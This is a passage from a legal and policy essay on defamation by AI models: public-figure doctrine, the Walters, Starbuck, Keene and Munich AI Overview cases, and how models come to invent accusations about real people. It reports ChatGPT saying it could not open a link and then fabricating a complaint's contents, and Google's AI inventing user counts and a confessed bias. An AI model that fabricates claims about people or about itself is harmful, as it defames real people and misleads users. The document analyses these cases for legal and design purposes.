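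The U.S. Supreme Court gave a historical basis for its rule in *Sullivan* itself, citing the controversy over the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. Madison and Jefferson condemned the act as unconstitutional even though it allowed truth as a defence, and Congress later repaid the fines. The Court also noted that the award to Sullivan was a thousand times the largest fine under Alabama's criminal libel law, so a civil suit could frighten critics more than a prosecution. Bomboy (2026), writing for the National Constitution Center, reports that supporters see *Sullivan* as an important safeguard for the press. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) welcomed the order and called Dershowitz's case a SLAPP, a lawsuit that uses legal costs to silence critics.

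The historical answer is much stronger for officials than for public figures, because the Sedition Act protected people in government and a football director is not in government. Harlan made a similar point in *Butts*. Gorsuch's complaint about careless publishers also has some merit, and it would apply more strongly to a company that chose not to test what its assistant says about people.

Still, four justices must vote to hear a case, and Quinn reports in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* that only Thomas and Gorsuch have shown interest in reconsidering *Sullivan*. It therefore remains the law in late 2026. But refusing to hear a case doesn't endorse the rule, and a company that based its policy on actual malice would have to rewrite that policy if the Court changed the rule.

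### Politicians in European and English law

Other legal systems protect political criticism without this rule. In 1975 Peter Michael Lingens, a magazine publisher in Vienna, accused Chancellor Bruno Kreisky of base opportunism for supporting a party leader who had served in the SS. Austrian courts fined Lingens because he could not prove the accusation was true. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression. The judges said that politicians must accept wider criticism than private people because they knowingly expose themselves to close scrutiny. They also treated the accusation as a value judgement, which cannot be proved, rather than a statement of fact. They did not say that Kreisky had to tolerate invented facts.

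English law has no actual-malice rule. In 1999, in a suit by the former Irish prime minister Albert Reynolds, the House of Lords declined to create a special privilege for political reporting. A publisher usually has to prove that a damaging statement is true or rely on another defence. For example, the Defamation Act 2013 provides a defence for someone who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. That defence depends on the subject of the statement and the publisher's conduct, not on whether the claimant is a public or private figure.

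The English burden of proof would be too harsh as a general rule for human critics, for the reasons given in *Sullivan*. But for an assistant's own factual claims, English law's attention to what the publisher had reason to believe is a better model than the actual malice standard. *Lingens* is a good guide to how much criticism a politician should have to tolerate.

### Whether the reasons apply to an assistant

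The first reason in *Gertz*, that public people can respond to accusations, mostly fails in a private chat. Senator Haldane can call a press conference if a newspaper accuses her of taking a bribe, but she can't respond to the same accusation in a chat she never sees. Even for newspapers, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded in *Gertz* that a reply seldom undoes the harm, since "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

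The senator still has an advantage over Dr Haldane, because an assistant is more likely to find her side of the story. The D.C. Circuit's *Eric Waldbaum v. Fairchild Publications, Inc* (1980) treats earlier press coverage as evidence that someone can get a correction heard. An assistant can also search that coverage. If the senator has publicly denied an allegation, the assistant can include her denial in its answer. Dr Haldane has probably never issued a public statement that an assistant could include.

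The second reason is stronger. The senator asked voters for power, and they need to be able to examine and criticize how she uses it. Their criticism is just as valuable when an assistant helps them develop it. But she accepted scrutiny from people, including their usual mistakes and exaggerations, and it is hard to see how that includes an accusation that a machine made up. *Gertz* itself finds "no constitutional value in false statements of fact".

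*Sullivan* was also about the fear of lawsuits, which the company that runs an assistant may feel even though the assistant doesn't. When OpenAI blocked Brian Hood's name, it also kept voters in his shire from getting true answers about their mayor, the kind of loss the justices feared in 1964. *Sullivan* is therefore a good argument against refusing to discuss politicians.

### How much to discuss, and how sure to be

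If a policy labels people "public" or "private", that label can easily end up determining two separate things: how much the assistant may discuss, including whether it will help criticise the person or go into their past, and how sure it must be before it states a damaging claim as fact.

A person's status is a good guide to how much an assistant should discuss about them. An assistant can discuss Senator Haldane's votes, donors and broken promises, and it should help a user who thinks she is a disgrace to the state say so. It should not discuss Dr Haldane's divorce, even if the divorce is well documented.

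Whether someone is a public or a private figure is a poor guide to how sure the assistant must be about a claim. The assistant needs support it can point to for both "Senator Haldane took $40,000 from a road contractor" and "Dr Haldane overbilled a patient by $40,000". The senator's fame does not make an unsupported claim more likely to be true. If the required certainty varies at all, it should be higher for little-known people, because models make more mistakes about them and the assistant can find fewer published replies from them.

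People most often confuse the two questions when an allegation is unproven. Suppose two newspapers report that the ethics committee is investigating the senator's dealings with the contractor. Voters need to know about the inquiry, so the assistant should say who alleges what, how she has responded and that the allegation is unproven. Her office justifies discussing the charge, but not presenting it as true. If an anonymous online review accuses the dentist of fraud, by contrast, the assistant could accurately say that the review exists, but repeating it would spread the accusation among the dentist's patients on very little evidence.

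This standard is stricter than the one the Times had to meet in 1964, and it could make assistants timid about powerful people if a company enforced it by having the assistant refuse. But following it is easier for an assistant than it was for a newspaper, which faced ruinous damages for an honest mistake. An assistant that can't support a claim only has to search again, attribute the claim to whoever made it or leave it out, and it can still help a user write a harshly critical leaflet about the senator's real votes.

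### A test for each question about a person

Five considerations usually settle how much an assistant should discuss:

1. **Office.** Does the person hold or seek public office, and how much power comes with it? *Sullivan* left open how far down the ranks of government employees the rule extends. The senator's chief of staff, who negotiates bills, has a public role, and her receptionist does not.
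2. **Chosen prominence.** Did the person seek attention or influence? Appearing in the news is not enough. In a 1976 case about a much-reported divorce, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the wife was not a public figure, because she had no special prominence in public affairs and had not tried to influence a public controversy.
3. **The controversy at issue.** Is the user asking about the dispute that the person entered, or about something else?
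4. **Time elapsed.** Is the person's public role current? In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a man who had failed to appear before a grand jury in 1958 was a private figure when a book called him a Soviet agent 16 years later. The majority relied on his never having sought attention, but two justices would have relied on the passage of time.
5. **Bearing on the public role.** Would the answer help someone judge how the person does the job? For officials this covers a good deal of private conduct, since *Gertz* includes "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office".

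The first two show whether a person has a public role, and the other three show whether the user's question concerns that role. The same person can therefore be a proper subject for one question but not another, so an assistant should not store "public" or "private" as a permanent label. It also needs to know whom the user means. If someone asks about "Ruth Haldane" and nothing else in the conversation identifies her, the assistant should ask which Ruth Haldane the user means or make clear which one it is describing.

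The assistant can answer most questions about the senator. Her health is normally her own business, but not if illness has kept her from voting for three months. A shoplifting charge from when she was 17 is old and has little to do with her work. If reliable sources have covered it, the assistant can confirm it to a voter who asks, but shouldn't volunteer it in a summary of her career.

Glenn Obermark is a candidate, so American courts would apply the same demanding standard to claims about his fitness for office as they would for the senator. His questionnaire, his views on the school budget and any drunk-driving conviction are open to discussion. So are his store's unpaid taxes, particularly if he is campaigning on his skill with money. But he has appeared in only two newspaper stories and has no press office, so he is nearly as vulnerable to a false claim as the dentist. The assistant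 should discuss him as a candidate but check its facts as carefully as it would for a private person. If he loses and goes back to selling hardware, his campaign stays open to discussion, but five years later his finances are private again.

Dr Haldane holds no office and has sought no attention, but the state licenses her as a dentist. A patient who asks whether the dental board has ever disciplined her has a good reason to ask, and the assistant should consult the board's register or link to it. If she starts writing newspaper columns against fluoride in the water supply, the assistant may discuss her arguments and her funding, but still not her divorce.

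### Hard cases

A crime victim, such as someone who survives a shooting, has neither sought attention nor taken on a public role. The assistant can explain what the trial established, including the victim's testimony if it matters to the verdict, but it should not give out her address or speculate about whether she provoked the attack. If she later campaigns for a gun law, the assistant can discuss her campaign and the claims she makes in it, but not her medical records.

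American courts are not always this protective of people whom events make newsworthy. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes a 1985 case in which a court treated an air traffic controller on duty during a major plane crash as an involuntary public figure. Assistants should follow a stricter standard than that decision. People will reasonably ask what the controller did that day, but he did not choose the attention, and it does not justify an assistant being less careful about the facts.

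**A viral teenager.** A classmate films a 15-year-old shouting at a teacher, and the video gets 12 million views. The teenager is now widely recognisable but did not choose to be. An assistant can discuss the video and the argument over school discipline that followed without naming the teenager or the school. If a user already has the teenager's name, the assistant should not help them find out more. A teenager who runs a channel with sponsors has chosen some prominence, so the videos and sponsorship deals are fair subjects, but home and school remain private. The passage of time should count heavily in favour of privacy for anyone who was a child at the time, so an assistant should not summarise the shouting video for an employer who asks about it ten years later.

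**A politician's child.** Senator Haldane's 16-year-old son did not run for office. His grades, his friends and his arrest at a party are not the public's business merely because his mother is a senator. If the senator got the police to drop the charge, that raises a serious question about her conduct, and an assistant can say that she intervened for a family member, usually without naming him. Her adult daughter chose to work as a lobbyist for the road contractor, which bears directly on her mother's votes, so voters can ask about the daughter's clients and fees, but not about her marriage.

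## When a company is liable for its assistant's false statements

Few judges have ruled on whether a company is liable for its assistant's false statements, which is a separate question from how much fault a claimant must prove as a public or private figure. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, covers five disputes up to mid-November 2026. OpenAI won one, Meta settled one, two are still in American courts, and one, Brian Hood's, never became a lawsuit. No court has awarded damages in any of them. Eugene Volokh, who keeps a running list in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, has counted at least nine such suits in the United States.

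### Whose statement it is

An American company's most obvious defence is Section 230, a 1996 statute that forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a stranger posts on a forum that Dr Haldane lost her licence, she can sue the stranger but not the forum. The statute doesn't protect a service's own content, and it treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. If an assistant makes up the story about Dr Haldane's licence, nobody else provided the information, so the statute may not protect the company.

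Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that whether a company is liable depends on the technical details of its system. An assistant that copies a passage from a web page and links to it is much like a search engine, but one that composes its own paragraph is not. The James Madison Institute published an essay with the contrary argument, that a model that remixes and predicts speech is probably a computer service rather than a content provider. The essay allows for exceptions in which a service can be responsible for what it creates.

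The institute's argument works for a faithful summary of a mistaken newspaper story, because the newspaper made the mistake and Dr Haldane can sue it. The argument is weak for a hallucination, because no other provider wrote it. The companies haven't relied on the argument much. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in the suit by the radio host Mark Walters, cites three sections of the Georgia code but not Section 230 or any other federal statute. Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Delaware judge to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit. The companies may be avoiding the argument because a loss would give later claimants a precedent.

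The California case *Bouck* points the same way. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court let claims against a social media company proceed on the theory that its generative tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The court ruled before considering any evidence, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

A German court has answered the question more directly. In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with "Betrugsmasche" (fraud scheme), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. Above the links, Google's AI Overview said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, described the supposed scheme and advised victims what to do. The publisher said that the summary had confused it with unrelated companies.

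On May 28, 2026, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the overview was Google's own statement and ordered the company to stop making most of the claims in it. The judges noted that Google's system had written the answer in its own words and arranged it under its own headings. Above all, the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. One listed source, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google alone controlled the feature and its algorithms.

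Under German law, ordinary search engines have to act only when someone tells them about an obvious violation, because people could hardly use the internet without search and a search company can't investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI summaries, because people can find their way around the web without them and Google can at least compare a summary with the pages beneath it. The search engine rule would also have left the publisher with nobody to sue, because the owners of those pages had never made the accusation.

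Four days later a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, explains that the court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims because users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The firm finds this view closer to how search works in practice. This is a fair account of summaries that match their sources, but it leaves open who is responsible for an accusation that appears in none of them.

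The Munich order is interim, and Google has announced an appeal, according to ASIS. Even so, comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court did, is a better test than asking whether AI in general is a publisher or a tool. This test also suits an assistant that works without search, because there are no sources to share the responsibility.

### Whether a reader would take it as fact

Walters's case began with Frederick Riehl, a friend of his who edits a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI, Riehl had already seen a press release about the suit when he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and supplied only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but later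 in the same chat it summarised the complaint anyway. The summary said the complaint accused Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money.

Riehl had seen several warnings. OpenAI lists one at sign-up, one in the terms of use and a line under the text box saying that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He was using a model with no internet connection and little information about events after 2021, and he had seen ChatGPT make things up before. He also had the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he had confirmed the accusation was false. He never published it.

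In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave OpenAI summary judgment, finding nothing for a jury to decide. Her first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her conclusion that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken it as "actual facts" without trying to verify it. She added that Riehl himself did not believe it.

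This part of the ruling depends heavily on who read the statement. Few people check an accusation with the original document open. A patient who asks an assistant whether Dr Haldane has ever lost a malpractice case doesn't have the court file, and may have asked to avoid looking for one. If the patient believes a false answer and books with another dentist, very little of Cason's reasoning applies. Goldman, a law professor, observes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing these suits.

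Google made the same argument in Delaware Superior Court and lost, at least for now. The court noted that Delaware law doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement. Judge Meghan Adams had no evidence of how the warnings were worded, how prominent they were or whether people who asked about Starbuck saw them, and she declined to assume any of that in Google's favour. Walters lost after both sides had exchanged evidence, a stage Starbuck's case has not reached.

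A federal judge in Chicago apparently reached a similar result in September 2026. Google's AI Overviews had said that James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and called the overviews a starting point for research. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin found that the two sides disputed whether the notice had appeared, and let part of the case proceed.

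The Munich judges went further and rejected the warning argument outright. German law already protects people against a false headline even if the article corrects it, because many readers see only the front page. An AI Overview also reads as a complete answer. Google's lawyers said users know they should check it against the links, but the judges replied that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone treated the overviews as unreliable and checked every link. This good reply also applies to any assistant whose maker advertises it as a way to save time.

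Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a disclaimer, like terms of use, doesn't waive a defamed person's claim, because that person never agreed to it. People can also be liable for passing on a rumour even if they say it may be wrong. Volokh also quotes OpenAI's concern, in its GPT-4 documentation, that hallucinations may become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. Today's assistants are far more accurate than the one Riehl used in 2023, so a general warning probably does less to make readers sceptical than it did then.

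Walters tried to use the warnings as evidence against OpenAI. In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he says it is hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information". That goes too far, because a company can know that one answer in 200 is wrong without knowing which one, just as a newspaper editor knows that tomorrow's paper will contain a mistake somewhere. For the same reason, a warning is of limited use to readers, who learn that something may be false but have to guess which sentence.

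### Whether anyone else read it

Starbuck's complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include false accusations of rape, stalking and child abuse, and false claims that he had a criminal record and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four describe him as taking part in the riot at the US Capitol. Claims Journal (2026) described the case as being about Bard, Google's first chatbot, but Bard's 2023 answers are only background. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

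Google objected that Starbuck hadn't said who received the false statements. He mentioned his children and colleagues, and two unnamed people who had approached him in person. One asked about assault allegations, and the other believed he had been at the riot. He also relied on an answer Google's AI gave a user, according to which it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

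Google replied that Starbuck could hardly accuse its AI of habitually producing false statements and then rely on its output that 2.8 million people had received something false about him. Adams allowed him to rely on the number. As in Governor Newsom's suit against Fox, the factual allegations counted as true at this stage, and it was "at least possible" that the AI tracked its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated into giving that number. If the number was right, she could infer that some of those people saw the outputs he was suing over.

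The number is very probably another hallucination. A language model has no built-in record of its conversations with other people, and it can invent a seven-digit figure as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction. Google's server logs should settle the matter once the two sides exchange evidence, but until then the company has to defend itself against a figure that its own product produced.

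Adams treated a second "admission" the same way. Google's AI had allegedly said it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. She called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before any evidence had been presented. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) repeats the word "sensational".

None of this means that Starbuck is likely to win. Adams wrote that she was not endorsing the truth of anything in the complaint. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed that it can for the purposes of its motion. A claim can still fail after a judge refuses to dismiss it, as Walters's did. After Cason refused to dismiss his claim, Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, warned companies about the possible liability. Sixteen months after that refusal,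 Cason ruled against Walters on every ground.

### Fault and the strict-liability objection

Cason's second ground was that OpenAI had not been at fault. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT to the public was itself negligent, because OpenAI knew it would sometimes hallucinate. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, under which a company could not operate a large language model at all without being liable for any mistake the model made, however careful the company had been.

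The objection is right about Walters's case. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". But the objection defeats only the claim that releasing a fallible model is negligent, so a plaintiff could still argue that the company left out a particular safeguard.

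Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a month about named people, and 400 of them falsely accuse someone of a crime. Suppose also that the company could run an automatic check on every criminal accusation for $2,000 a month, which would catch 300 of the 400. A company that refuses to spend the money looks careless about those 300. If it runs the check and 100 false accusations still get through, it has probably taken reasonable care, and the people accused may have no claim under a negligence rule, though they would under strict liability. Courts regularly weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent when they judge the design of cars and machinery.

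The standard Cason applied requires a publisher to show the skill and care normal in its profession. Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI essentially sets that standard, so it will nearly always meet it, while smaller firms may not. In American negligence law, however, following industry practice isn't always enough. In a 1932 case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The appeals court held the owners responsible even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. No one knows yet whether a court would apply the same reasoning to a missing fact-check.

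Google's lawyers told the Munich court at the hearing that holding the company responsible for its own summaries would end the use of AI in search, but the judges found that the lawyers had offered nothing to support this. German law doesn't require fault before a court orders someone to stop making a false statement. This is a form of strict liability, but it burdens a company much less than strict liability for damages, because the company has to change an answer instead of paying for every past reader.

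Public figures must also prove actual malice. Cason treated Walters as a public figure and found that nobody at OpenAI had reason to expect this particular output to be false. A claimant has to show what the people responsible for the statement knew, because malice can't be proved against a company in general. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before it appears, so in practice public figures can rarely win a claim over a first false statement, though their chances improve once they have complained.

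### What changes after a complaint

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) sets out two routes to liability, one of which depends on the company being told about the false statement. Volokh concedes that a company will almost never know, when it designs a system, that the system will defame a particular person. But suppose Dr Haldane writes to say that the assistant has invented a malpractice finding against her, and encloses the dental board's letter. If the company leaves the answer as it is, it now knows that the statement is false or is reckless about it. Under the resulting duty, which Volokh calls "notice and blocking", the company has to stop the assistant from repeating that falsehood but can let it answer other questions about her.

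Starbuck's case may test the idea. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawyers sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 outputs came two days after the second letter. Google objected that lawyers don't control what a model says. Adams was not convinced that the letters had gone to the wrong department, since running such a product is "certainly a team effort".

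But she had not seen the letters, and their contents could decide the case. Google would not learn about a false shooting claim from a letter about a false rape accusation. Keene has the same problem. He says he complained twice in May 2025 and again after June 27, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. He alleges in his amended complaint that in June 2026 an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence, which his earlier complaints should have prevented. He also alleges that in September another overview called him a former drug "kingpin", which looks like a new claim.

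Blocking a false statement after a complaint works when the model keeps repeating that statement, but models can also produce new ones. A company that has received complaints about five different false statements about the same man should know that its system is unreliable about him, and waiting for a sixth complaint is hard to defend. The company should require a source for any damaging claim about him, although its assistant could still answer questions about his work.

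Volokh's second route, negligent design, doesn't depend on a complaint. It is based on product liability, where a claimant argues that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. His example is a failure to add code that checks quotations and blocks invented ones. A program can do this without judging whether the accusation is true, because it only has to check whether the quoted words appear in the article the assistant cites.

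He acknowledges that lay judges and juries would have to assess technical arguments about which designs are feasible, as they already do with drugs, cars and surgery. He also accepts that allowing sound claims would bring in unsound ones, which companies would have to pay lawyers to answer. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, he identifies what may be the best argument for immunity, that an assistant gives users a valuable first attempt at research which they can check before relying on it. The theory describes Riehl well, but it fits someone choosing a dentist or a tenant much less well, because that person may reject a candidate after one unfavorable answer without checking it.

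Other scholars' disagreements with Volokh are mostly about emphasis. John Goldberg of Harvard, who reviewed the article for JOTWELL, finds most of the analysis persuasive, including the conclusion that AI companies are more exposed than traditional internet platforms, but he finds the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim" than Volokh does. A second JOTWELL review compares two related articles. Nina Brown starts from product liability, as Volokh's negligent-design theory does. Jane Bambauer first asks whether a company owes a duty of care over its model's speech, and she expects state courts to let free-speech values limit that duty. She notes that careless speech has always existed on a very large scale.

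Her caution matters most for politicians. A rule that punishes companies for ignoring complaints makes them more tempted to give in to Senator Haldane's lawyers over a real ethics inquiry. The Munich ruling offers a way to limit this risk. Google told the court that it couldn't know whether the accusations were true. The judges answered that Google could at least have compared the overview with its sources, without contacting the owners of those pages, and that it had not done so even after two complaints. If the senator complains, the company can make the same comparison. It would find two newspaper reports of the inquiry, and could keep the answer up and add her denial. If Dr Haldane complains, it would find no source that supports the answer.

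### What counts as damage

Walters lost on damages too. He conceded in his deposition that the answer had caused him no loss. Georgia law also requires a plaintiff to request a retraction before a court can award punitive damages, and he had not asked OpenAI for one. Riehl was apparently the only person who saw the falsehood. He and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat it, but OpenAI says there is no evidence that they succeeded.

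Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 because Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state attorney general was suing it. A business's loss is easier to prove than a person's embarrassment because the business can produce cancelled contracts. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not rule on the defamation claim.

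Starbuck relied on emotional distress. He said he feared that someone would attack his family over crimes he had not committed, and that he had already received death threats. Adams held that this was enough for the case to proceed under either Delaware or Tennessee law. Starbuck's earlier suit, against Meta, settled in August 2025, with Starbuck agreeing to advise the company on political bias and hallucinations. Neither side disclosed a payment. Keene's amended complaint gives $2.5 million on its first page but later asks for $250 million, written as "$250.000.000".

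Damages are often the wrong remedy for a private person. The Munich publisher sought none and won a court order under which Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. Dr Haldane would gain more from a similar order than from two years of litigation like Walters's, and a sensible company would do what such an order requires without making her go to court.

### When a user publishes the falsehood

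If Riehl had printed the embezzlement story, Walters would have had a much better claim, but mainly against Riehl. In a 2025 article for AEI, the legal scholar Clay Calvert considers a journalist who publishes a chatbot's falsehood in a newspaper. Under Cason's reasoning, the victim would have a slim chance against the AI company and a better one against the newspaper. Calvert calls that sound policy because it encourages companies to warn users and invest in reducing errors.

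This division of liability makes sense for a professional journalist, because a reporter who has read the warnings and skips the check is careless in an ordinary way. But the same warnings weaken the claim against the company and strengthen the claim against the user. If courts accept that fully, a company could move most of its legal risk onto its customers with one line of small print. The original answer is still a separate publication to the user, and in some cases the company could also be liable for a repetition it should have foreseen.

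The gap is worse for political material. Suppose Glenn Obermark believes the assistant's made-up claim about his opponent's unpaid taxes and prints it in a leaflet that 3,000 households read a week before the vote. As a candidate, his opponent has to prove actual malice, but Obermark had no doubts about the claim and nobody at the AI company knew of it. Obermark and the company may both escape liability.

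If the leaflet had accused the opponent's accountant, a private figure, Obermark's failure to check would probably be negligence, but the company's position would be the same. Designers therefore have the least legal reason to be careful with drafts about candidates, where a mistake can do great public harm. An assistant should mark any damaging fact it adds to a draft and give the source, so the user knows what to check.

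A company's Section 230 argument is strongest when the user supplied the false statement, because the information came from somebody else. This happens when a user tells an assistant to write that Dr Haldane drills healthy teeth, or pastes in a false post and asks for a tidier version. The argument gets weaker with each detail the assistant adds, such as a named patient or the date of a complaint.

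### Warnings, complaints and records

General warnings are worth keeping, since they helped OpenAI in Georgia and may yet help Google, but a company should not count on them. The most useful warning in the Walters case was a specific one, when ChatGPT correctly told Riehl that it couldn't open the link. If it had stopped there and asked him to paste the text, there would have been no lawsuit. An assistant that doesn't have a document should decline to summarise it, whatever general warning appears under the text box.

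The company must also be able to prove which disclaimers its users saw. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because nothing before her showed which ones had appeared, and Durkin faced a dispute about whether there was a disclaimer at all. Keeping a dated copy of each version of the notice, and a record of the products and countries in which it appeared, takes little effort.

A company needs one working route for complaints. The Munich publisher's lawyers sent Google a letter and an email on February 2. An apparently automatic reply the same day said that Google could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the letter, the overview still made much the same accusations, and Google did not ask for more information until February 24. A later version told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.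 Whoever receives a complaint, whether a lawyer, a press officer or an engineer with an account on X, should be able to pass it to the people who can correct the answer. The company should record when the complaint arrived, the exact claim in dispute, the evidence provided and who decided what to do.

In their suits, Starbuck and Keene both present Google's failure to act on complaints as evidence of malice. A company that had corrected the answer promptly would be in a much better position. It would therefore be a poor reading of these cases to conclude, as some companies may, that it is safer not to know about errors because a complaint turns an innocent error into a reckless one.

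Logs of the chatbot's answers can help either side. They could show whether three people or 30,000 received a false claim about Dr Haldane, and they would replace the chatbot's figure of 2,843,917 with a real count. Logs also contain private conversations, so a company should not keep them all indefinitely in case someone sues. A reasonable compromise is to preserve the answers that contain a disputed claim once a complaint arrives, and to remove the users' identities unless a court needs them.

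The assistant should also stop making up answers about the company that built it. If a user asks how many people have seen a false claim, or whether engineers built in a bias against someone, the assistant should say it has no access to that information and link to the complaint form. If it invents a confession, it makes a false statement about the company's staff, who are also real people.

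## Keeping answers about people accurate, and correcting them

An assistant can make a false claim about someone in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For instance, a search tool can find information about a little-known dentist, but it may also return pages about a different dentist.

### How false claims arise

Many invented claims start with a gap in what the model has learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year. A model that has read thousands of dissertation titles can easily make up a plausible one without having seen his. Training and testing also reward guesses. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average,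 while admitting ignorance earns none.

Obscure people are most at risk from fabricated answers. Earlier research reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models fabricate more about subjects that appear less often in their training data. *PhantomBench* itself tested models on concepts that don't exist, and found that they behave much as they do with rare real ones.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was, according to a complaint the privacy group noyb (2025) filed on his behalf. ChatGPT produced a story in which two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and he was serving a 21-year sentence for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. No one has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the sons in the story was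 close to the real one.

The true details make the story more dangerous because they identify this Holmen, and a neighbour who recognises the town and the three boys may believe the rest. It is unclear how the details got into the answer. The model may have learned scattered facts about him, or it may have got them right by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and three sons are not unusual.

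An assistant can also produce a false biography entirely from true statements by merging two people. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a database built with a language model that merged two women named Eleonora Gonzaga. One was the mother of a duke of Urbino, and the other married the Holy Roman Emperor 72 years after the first died.

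In December 2025 a Google AI Overview falsely said that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was on the national sex offender registry and had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring of a child and assault causing bodily harm. Because of this error, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert on December 19, and it later apologised publicly, according to Particle.news' *Ashley MacIsaac Sues Google Over AI Summary*. The overview had probably drawn on real material about somebody else, since National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) calls the error a mix-up and Google's spokesperson spoke generally of cases where the feature "misinterprets web content".

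MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026, asking for C$1.5 million. On July 29 he filed a notice ending the suit, and The Canadian Press (2026) got no immediate comment from him or Google. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether Google was liable. The false summary no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal.

Even with the right document, a model can attribute a statement to the wrong person. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared how a model and a human research assistant named the speakers in meeting transcripts. When both gave a name, they usually agreed, but for 125 speakers the names were completely different. In 86% of those cases, the name the model gave appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so it had usually assigned a real person's name to somebody else's words. An assistant that did this with a school-board meeting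 could attribute an angry parent's insult to Glenn Obermark and link to a genuine transcript as proof.

Search agents sometimes settle on a person too early. In a case from *SearchAuditor* (2026), a user described someone and asked for the surname. The agent found a search snippet from a crossword-solving site that mentioned a South Sudanese person. It treated this unverified snippet as a clue to the person's identity, searched for a South Sudanese economist and gave the surname of one it found.

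Some errors turn an accuser or bystander into the accused. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, describes a journalist who had covered trials for years. ChatGPT mixed him up with the cases he wrote about and called him a criminal. It also said that Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, took part in bribery that he had actually exposed. In both cases, many articles mention the name and the crime together, and only a few words in each show who did what.

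*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a likely explanation. When its models chose the wrong one of two scientists, it seemed to be because a learned association between a person and an institution, prize or field overrode the condition in the question. If models link names to crimes in the same way, the people most at risk are those connected to crimes through their work or bad luck, such as judges, lawyers, reporters, witnesses and victims. Dr Haldane would also be at risk if she testified as an expert at another dentist's malpractice trial.

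Finally, the user's question may contain the falsehood. "Why did Dr Haldane lose her licence?" assumes that she lost it. If she didn't, an assistant that explains why has to invent a reason. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, handled false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

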